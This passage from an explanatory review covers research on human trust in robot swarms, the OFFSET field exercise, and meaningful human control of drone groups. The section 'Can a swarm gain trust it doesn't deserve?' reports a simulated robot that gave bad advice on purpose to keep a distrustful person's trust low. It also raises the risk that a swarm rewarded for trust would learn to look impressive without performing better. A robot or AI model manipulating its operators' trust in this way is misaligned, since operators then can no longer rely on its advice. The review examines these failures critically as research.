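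When the swarm was highly reliable, participants accepted a larger share of its right recommendations but rejected a smaller share of its wrong ones. They may still have made fewer errors overall. For example, if reliability rose from 60 to 90 per cent and the share of wrong recommendations that operators rejected fell from 80 to 50 per cent, the number they wrongly accepted would fall from 8 to 5 in every 100 recommendations. The more reliable swarm would cause less harm, even though its operator would be less likely to catch each mistake.

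In *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (2020), Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass asked whether it matters why people trust a swarm. Thirty-two participants worked with swarms that varied in reliability and transparency. Trust was associated with more reliance and faster responses, whether it came from reliability or transparency. But people tended to reject fewer wrong recommendations when their trust was based on reliability, and more when it was based on transparency.

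Two operators could give the same trust rating but differ in how well they catch mistakes. One trusts the drones because their last 20 recommendations were right, and so accepts the next one too. The other trusts them because the display shows their evidence, and so notices when they mistake a chimney for a person.

Hussein and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary when people take part in decisions, especially if the swarm is highly reliable. Hepworth and colleagues likewise argue that transparency enables trustworthy teaming. The correlations make the conclusion plausible but do not show that every kind of transparency helps. In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, access to better images raised trust without significantly changing how many casualties people identified correctly.

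### Trust under different levels of autonomy

*Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* (Nam, Li and colleagues, 2018) examines how trust changes when people hand over control. Twenty people searched for 100 hidden targets with 32 simulated robots. They chose the flock's heading in the manual condition. In the autonomous condition, a search algorithm chose it and they could only watch.

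The mixed condition allowed both manual and autonomous search. If the swarm had found three targets or fewer in the last 15 seconds, an alert appeared. If the poor results continued for 10 seconds, the software recommended switching to the other mode, and 10 seconds later it switched automatically. Participants could switch at any time and reverse an automatic switch. They rated their trust on a slider at least every 30 seconds.

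| Average result | Manual | Mixed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (−10 to 10) | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Targets found | 74.3 | 66.4 | 55.6 |
| Correlation between trust and current performance | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.14 |

Participants trusted the swarm most when they were steering it themselves, and they reported a much lower workload in the autonomous condition. Across the three conditions, average trust matched average performance, but within a trial, trust hardly followed performance. Even in the autonomous condition, the correlation was 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. The difference between the conditions was significant. Nam and colleagues suggest that people who only watch become more aware of the situation, but they did not test awareness with probes.

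Only the mixed condition gave participants a choice about handing over control. Their trust averaged 1.9 when they switched modes themselves and 4.0 when the software did it, so low trust seems to have led them to act. But they almost never switched unless the software had recommended it. The alert about poor performance may have both lowered their trust and prompted them to switch.

There is also little sign that operators switched at good moments. They spent 38 per cent of the mixed trials in autonomous search. Averaging the results of the other two conditions, weighted by the time spent in each mode, gives an estimate of about 67 targets, and operators found 66. The estimate is rough, but they should have found more than that if they had handed over control when the algorithm was likely to do better.

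Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, concluded that people base their decisions more on a swarm's physical characteristics than on its performance, which is hard to see. In the group's earlier work, trust depended most on how well the robots' headings were aligned and how widely they had spread out. An operator in the flood might therefore trust a well-aligned swarm over empty fields more than a poorly aligned one that is finding people.

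### When stated trust and behaviour differ

*Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021) compared what people said about a swarm with what they did. Twenty-three people watched 256 simulated robots search for targets and earned 10 cents for each target found. After a minute, between 5 and 50 per cent of the robots failed, and participants could then change the swarm's heading once.

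People who rated the swarm as more trustworthy also said they were more willing to rely on it (correlation 0.35). Neither rating was related to their measured reliance, which was how long they waited before changing the heading (correlations −0.01 and −0.10).

The pandemic cut the experiment short, so it could have missed a modest relationship. Waiting is also an ambiguous measure. A participant might wait because they trust the swarm, because a later command works better (neglect benevolence), or because they haven't noticed the problem. In Pang and Liu's study, people noticed that something was wrong but rarely identified which drone was faulty. An operator who can't identify the faulty drone has to keep relying on the whole group or stop relying on all of it, and neither is fully appropriate.

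A later online experiment, *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, found that people intended to rely less on swarms that had lost more robots, even after the analysis controlled for the number of targets found. This caution may be sensible, since a depleted swarm has fewer robots in reserve. But the finding is about what people intended to do, and intentions were unrelated to behaviour in the experiment by Hamdan and colleagues.

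### Warm and competent swarms

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* (2025) tested whether a swarm's style of movement changes trust. In 20 trials, novices used an automated cloakroom whose robots moved either in a grid or more organically and adaptively. The style of movement affected how predictable people thought the robots were, but it was not a key driver of trust. The paper names performance and reliability as the key drivers instead, but comparing the two conditions can't establish this because performance was the same in both. Perceived predictability is also only an impression, and participants might have been no better at predicting where a robot on a grid would go.

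In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, 90 people watched simulated teams of ten robots search for a target area and rated how warm and how competent each team seemed. The 125 teams differed in the robots' speed, how far apart they stayed, and how long they broadcast the target's location before going there. Longer broadcasts made a team seem warmer, apparently because the robots seemed to be helping one another. Wider spacing made a team seem more competent, and speed affected neither rating.

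Ratings of competence and warmth predicted which teams people would prefer as teammates much better than performance did. On a common scale, the effect was 0.92 for competence, 0.74 for warmth and 0.12 for how quickly the team finished. The 0.12 probably understates the role of performance, because it leaves out any effect that works through perceived competence. People also gave all three ratings one after another, so a generally good impression could have raised them together.

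Sixteen other people then steered one robot in each team. The broad pattern of ratings remained, but operators gave lower ratings to teams that observers had rated high on both qualities, and higher ratings to teams that observers had rated low on both. The researchers attribute this shift to taking part. But they had selected the teams using ratings from only about 11 observers per team, so some of those ratings would have been unusually high or low by chance. New ratings would tend to be closer to the average even if taking part made no difference.

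Nobody in either part of the study had to accept or reject advice, so the results only describe which swarms people like. But they suggest that a designer could make the drones look more helpful by lengthening their broadcasts, and that the operator might then prefer a swarm that is no better at finding people.

### Estimating trust during a mission

Trust changes during a mission, but frequent questionnaires would interrupt the work, so researchers have tried to estimate trust from other data. In *A Kalman estimation model of human trust in supervisory control*, Li, Lewis and Sycara (2020) fitted a model to each operator and allowed for the time people need to take in what the display shows.

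Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, also allowed for people who lose trust faster than they gain it. In simplified form, their model is

next trust = A × current trust + B × recent performance + G

where performance is the recent rate of finding survivors compared with a longer-term average. A sets how much trust carries over, B how strongly performance affects it, and G a steady drift. The model uses one set of values when performance is below expectations and another when it is not.

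Fifty-one people supervised a simulated ring of robots searching for 30 survivors. They could widen the ring to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably, and they reported each rise or fall in their trust. The models fitted to these reports fell into three groups: 59 per cent of people were "ambivalent", 33 per cent "pessimistic" (quick to lose trust and slow to regain it) and 8 per cent "optimistic". Once a new person's group has been identified, that group's model can predict their trust without a long series of questions.

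The models need more work before a swarm acts on them. For the pessimistic group, both values of B are negative, so better performance lowers the predicted trust if nothing else changes. Performance also depended partly on the width the participant chose, so poor performance could be the operator's fault. Most importantly, the models predict how much trust people will report and have no term for how much the robots deserve.

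### The case for adapting to trust

Williams and colleagues plan to let the autonomous system use its estimate to guide the operator's trust towards an "appropriate equilibrium". Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue more fully for this kind of adaptation. They argue that a mission needs trust that is good enough for the task at hand, and that this requirement changes. For example, a slow, highly trusted rover might work alone to map an empty building, where little is at stake morally, while an unreliable drone flying near civilians should be under closer human control.

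If trust is too low, the robots could explain their actions, stay closer to their teammates or hand over more control. If trust is too high, they could warn people about their own limitations, which Webb and Hunt call "trust dampening". In the flood, the software might detect that the operator has accepted 30 sightings in a row without opening a video, and ask the operator to check the next image if it is blurred.

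Webb and Hunt propose estimating trust from signs such as overrides, close monitoring and how people move around the robots. In an earlier experiment with 22 people, each working with two robots, changes in trust correlated with how closely the person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. An operator in a command vehicle provides no such movement data, so software there would depend more on overrides.

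They suggest combining the signs in a Bayesian network, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives. As an invented example, suppose the software starts with a 30 per cent probability that the operator trusts the swarm too little. Such operators override a given recommendation 60 per cent of the time, and others do so 20 per cent of the time. After one override, the probability becomes

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 = 56 per cent

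But the operator may have been right to override the recommendation. Unless the software also checks whether the recommendation was wrong, it will treat a correct rejection as a loss of trust and try to restore that trust.

### Can a swarm gain trust it doesn't deserve?

A system that models its operator's trust can also exploit it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) showed this with a simulated robot that advised a person and planned ahead to earn mission rewards. If the robot assumed a distrustful person would do the opposite of what it recommended, it could gain by giving bad advice and keeping the person's trust low. The manipulation stopped when the robot instead assumed such a person would ignore its advice.

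The proposed correction gives the robot an extra reward for being trusted, which made it advise honestly even when trust started slightly below neutral. The correction is weaker near the end of a mission because the robot has little future trust left to earn. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) develops the idea by choosing the trust reward so that the robot gives up no more than a set amount of task performance.

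This answers the objection only if the robot has to earn trust by performing well. The 2023 model assumes that it does. In that model, average trust is α / (α + β), where α represents accumulated good experiences and β represents bad ones. With α = 8 and β = 2, average trust is 0.8, and the robot can raise it only by giving the person more good experiences.

Real operators also respond to aligned headings and prefer robots that seem helpful. A swarm rewarded for trust might therefore learn to fly in neat formation instead of searching better. Trust dampening would help only when the software detects its own limitations. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study, a drone reported nonexistent mist with high confidence, so a warning triggered by low confidence would not have appeared.

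A safer target would be the operator's rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection, with trust as only one clue to why those rates change. The software would then need data on which recommendations were right. In the flood, a boat crew soon discovers whether anyone is on the roof it was sent to, but nobody visits the roofs that the operator rejected. Unless crews also checked some of the rejected roofs, the software would have data on over-reliance but not on under-reliance, which leaves people stranded when the operator rejects a correct recommendation.

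## How much control do people have outside the laboratory?

By November 2026, Ukrainian soldiers were using software that lets one person manage a group of supply drones at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The drones take off one after another and fly to the designated point without GPS, which an enemy can jam. The operator can switch between drones with one click but takes manual control only in the final minutes.

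The ministry reports that the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the software systematically, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. It doesn't say how many deliveries, drones or operators there were before and after, so some of the increase may have come from extra drones or better weather. The number of deliveries is also weak evidence of what operators understood.

### Planned routes or a swarm?

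Software that calculates routes for a whole group is a central planner. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, suggests a way to tell such a group from a self-organised swarm. It gives the example of drones that each map one part of an area. If one drone fails and the others carry on as before, the map has a gap. In a self-healing swarm, the others divide the missing part among themselves. The Ukrainian ministry doesn't describe anything like this or suggest that the drones influence one another's routes.

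The ministry's picture of the display shows the drones on their routes, with altitude and voltage readings. Planning the routes centrally avoids the problem of emergent behaviour but does not solve it.

Manual control at the end of each delivery limits how many drones one person can handle. Suppose ten drones arrive one minute apart and each needs three minutes of manual control. The second drone waits two minutes for the operator, and the tenth waits 18. The operator would have to space out the launches, find help or let the software finish some of the deliveries.

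The US Department of War is developing the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one operator command different kinds of uncrewed vehicle together. It announced progress on 19 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The programme began in January with a prize challenge worth up to $100 million. Commanders should be able to state desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026).

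Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the organisations behind the challenge, said that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. This requirement covers the first two levels of the SAT framework but not the third, which is what the operator should expect next. It is still only an aim. The department will publish the results when the challenge ends.

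### One hundred robots in a mock town

The most detailed field evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested large groups of air and ground robots in mock towns built for army training. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied two commanders at the final exercise in November 2021 and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

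The commander worked in a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, with no direct view of the robots. There were three main ways to give orders:

- start part of a mission plan that the team had prepared in advance
- order a "tactic", such as surveying a building, and let the software choose the robots
- order a tactic and choose the robots by hand

A central dispatcher passed the orders on, and each robot planned its own path. The robots looked for printed tags that stood for clues, civilians, enemies and bombs. Some tags could "neutralise" a robot, stopping its task until a simulated medic revived it.

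Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Only 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3 per cent, counted as overload. But the overload was concentrated in a few difficult periods:

| Period | Robots available | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November, first 35 minutes, with important visitors watching | 91 physical | 16.2% of estimates |
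| 16 November, rest of the shift | 91 physical, 30 simulated | 4.7% of estimates |
| 17 November, 12:44 to 12:48, during network faults | 30 simulated | Continuous for 4 minutes 15 seconds |

The longest overload in the study came when the commander was directing only simulated robots. If the system around the robots keeps failing, their number is a poor guide to how hard they are to supervise.

The highest workload estimate came on 16 November, while the commander was trying to learn which drones were stuck above the launch area and whether returning drones had finished their tasks or met a simulated enemy. Another long overload came while the same commander was working out how many robots were still active. Both episodes suggest that not knowing the swarm's state was a large part of the burden. But Adams and colleagues measured workload and did not use situation awareness probes, so they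 can't say how much the commanders knew at other times.

Commanders normally waited for blocked drones to find their own way out. With the visitors watching, the commander intervened sooner to get the drones out over the town. Adams and colleagues link overload in the first five minutes partly to these extra orders. Operators may find it hard to wait in front of an audience, even when they know that waiting often works.

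### When the display was wrong

On 17 November, the network failed repeatedly for about an hour and a half, and each time the team restarted it, they also had to restart all the robots. The team launched physical drones at 13:31, in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour. The commander's display did not show their positions, and drones of one older model soon began falling from the sky, probably because of the wind. The commander could not issue orders until restoring the position reports, and began calling the older drones back at 13:37.

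In another case, the team kept giving orders even though the reports were at least half a minute late, which one commander later described as "flying blind."

Choosing robots by hand gave the commanders finer control, but they found it tedious and error-prone. In some shifts the software would assign real and simulated drones to the same task, so one commander had to pick out only simulated drones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people working in the launch area. The commanders also said that picking robots one by one left them no attention for higher-level decisions, so more manual control can reduce an operator's control over the mission.

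### The people behind one operator

One person commanded the robots, but many others kept them working. Drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so people had to keep replacing them. Safety spotters watched the field, another team member ran the dispatcher, and someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived neutralised drones. The commander didn't always choose the orders, because another team member could tell them which plan to start or which building to survey.

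Programmers could even redefine an order during the exercise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a separate OFFSET system whose drones landed in any clear spot when their batteries ran low. At the final exercise, the developers decided the drones should return to a recovery point instead. They wrote and simulated the change within two hours and used it that day with more than 70 drones. This made the fieldwork easier, but an operator who missed the update would have expected the drones to land somewhere else.

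Both commanders in the study by Adams and colleagues had helped develop the system they used. They knew, for example, that its route planner might ignore points placed too close together, or send a ground robot all the way around the town. A newly trained emergency worker would not know this. The study shows that experts with a supporting crew could direct such a group, but it does not show that any trained operator could.

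After the visitors left on 16 November, the commander deployed 103 different robots, but 30 of the 121 available were simulated. The robots also had to recognize printed tags, which are much easier to identify than the people or bombs they would look for in a real emergency. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more recognition errors could increase the commander's workload.

The figure of 3 per cent is a rough estimate. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, though one of the commanders considered vision the largest part of the work. The noise meter also failed often, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones. Stress probably raised some of the estimates. Adams was more cautious in an Oregon State University article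 than in the paper, and called the work a first step towards gathering more data, not a final solution.

A person can still catch errors that robots miss. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team of robots that explored underground for another DARPA programme, with one human supervisor. The designers had planned for very little human involvement, but in the first field deployment the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong kind of object or the wrong location. The developers also found that the supervisor's workload rose substantially as the team grew, although small interface improvements later reduced it.

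### When is human control meaningful?

Human control is meaningful when people have the understanding, time and means to affect the outcome, and can be held responsible for it. In the November 2026 report on human-swarm teams in crises, Longo argues that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. But the operator does not have to direct every movement, since a swarm can navigate, map and search by itself while people control its purpose, its limits and morally important decisions.

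Longo uses two conditions from earlier philosophical work. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the people responsible. If the incident commander in the flood decides that delivering medicine now matters more than mapping, a swarm that keeps mapping fails this condition. The second, tracing, requires at least one responsible person to understand, or be able to find out, what the system can do and what effects it might have.

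For the operator, these conditions lead to several practical requirements.

A display that highlights body heat helps the operator find some survivors, but may draw attention away from those whose heat the cameras can't detect. Longo therefore treats the choice of what to highlight as both a moral and a technical decision.

The operator's display should show conflicting data and the limits of the software's confidence, rather than reduce them to one score or colour. Longo cites a 2023 study in which measuring heart rates from a drone failed in a third of recordings. At that rate, drones checking 30 people on roofs would get no reading for about ten of them. If the display showed "no reading" in the same way as "no pulse", the operator might send help elsewhere.

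Operators need to be able to challenge unreliable data, and to question and reverse a change in the swarm's autonomy. They have little control if they can read a confidence score but not check or correct it. Longo would also give the people the system classifies a right to challenge it. In the flood, someone the drones have marked as a low priority would need a way to report an injury to the rescuers.

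For people to answer for the outcome, logs should record the reasons available at the time as well as the result. Without a clear division of responsibility, the operator tends to be blamed even when the design or the organisation is at fault.

OFFSET shows how easily a system can miss these requirements. On 17 November, the commander had the authority to recall the falling drones but could not do so for several minutes. When both commanders shared the robots the next day, the log did not record which of them had given an order. One also found it hard to tell whether events near the boundary between the two commanders' areas resulted from their own actions or their colleague's.

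These requirements are plausible, but Longo calls the design advice based on them "working hypotheses". Researchers would still have to test whether operators make better decisions when a system meets the requirements.

### Ukraine's supply drones against these conditions

The ministry's description is enough to make a partial assessment of the Ukrainian system.

| Requirement | What the ministry describes | What it leaves open |
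|---|---|---|
| Seeing | All drones on one interface, with their routes on a map | What the operator can see of the delivery point before taking control |
| Showing uncertainty | Nothing | How far a drone may be from its position on the map |
| Contesting | The operator chooses the area | Whether the operator can reject or redraw a route |
| Overriding | The operator can select any drone and takes manual control near the end | What happens if the connection fails |
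| Answering for the outcome | Nothing | What the system records, and who is responsible for a bad route |

The system's main strength is that people can override it. A person controls each drone during delivery, when a mistake is most likely to hurt someone on the ground, and has minutes rather than seconds to take over. The case that people have meaningful control is weaker during the flight, because an operator guiding one drone to its delivery point may not notice that another has left its route.

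Uncertainty is the most important gap because the drones fly without GPS. If a drone's estimate of its position drifts by 2 per cent of the distance flown, after 10 kilometres the drone could be 200 metres from its symbol on the map, and the symbol would look as exact as it did at take-off. A circle around the symbol that grew with the possible error would warn the operator. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* points out that aviation already requires systems to check the reliability of position data in real time, although such checks take time.

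The operator therefore appears to have meaningful control over where the drones are sent and how each delivery ends, provided the connection holds. The ministry has not published the details needed to tell whether this control extends to the rest of the flight. A simple test could show operators a drone that is off course and measure how many notice, how long they take and whether they can still correct it.

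### Little guidance and no settled law

Designers who want to meet these conditions have little research to guide them. For *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, Steane, Oakes and colleagues searched for human-factors research on people working with swarms. They found 143 articles and kept 55 after removing duplicates and screening the rest. These articles covered interaction strategies, interface design, management, operator monitoring and trust, but offered very little design guidance.

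Steane and colleagues suggest basing such guidance on meaningful human control, which they say requires people to be fully aware of decisions and to understand the situation comprehensively. Longo considers complete awareness an unrealistic demand, and asks instead whether people can recognise important reasons, respond to them in their roles and answer for what they do.

The laboratory evidence supports Longo on this point, since people often struggle to identify a faulty robot or predict where a flock will go. But a poor display could also pass a lower standard. Goal-directed task analysis, described earlier, could guard against this by turning what an operator must know for each decision into probe questions.

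The law is also unsettled. Longo notes that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems used in emergencies to dispatch help or decide which patients to treat first, which it classes as high-risk. For weapons, governments are only starting to write international rules. Travers (2026) reported in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* that states would soon discuss a possible basis for an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons at a UN conference in Geneva.

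The conference ended on 21 November with a pledge to develop rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The compromise does not settle whether the rules will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to US and Russian opposition.

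Rules on weapons would not cover drones that only carry supplies or search for survivors, but they would matter if an army used the same control software for attacks. The wording of these rules will be as important as their legal force, because a rule that required only a human operator would have been met on 17 November 2021, even as drones fell and the commander could not call them back.
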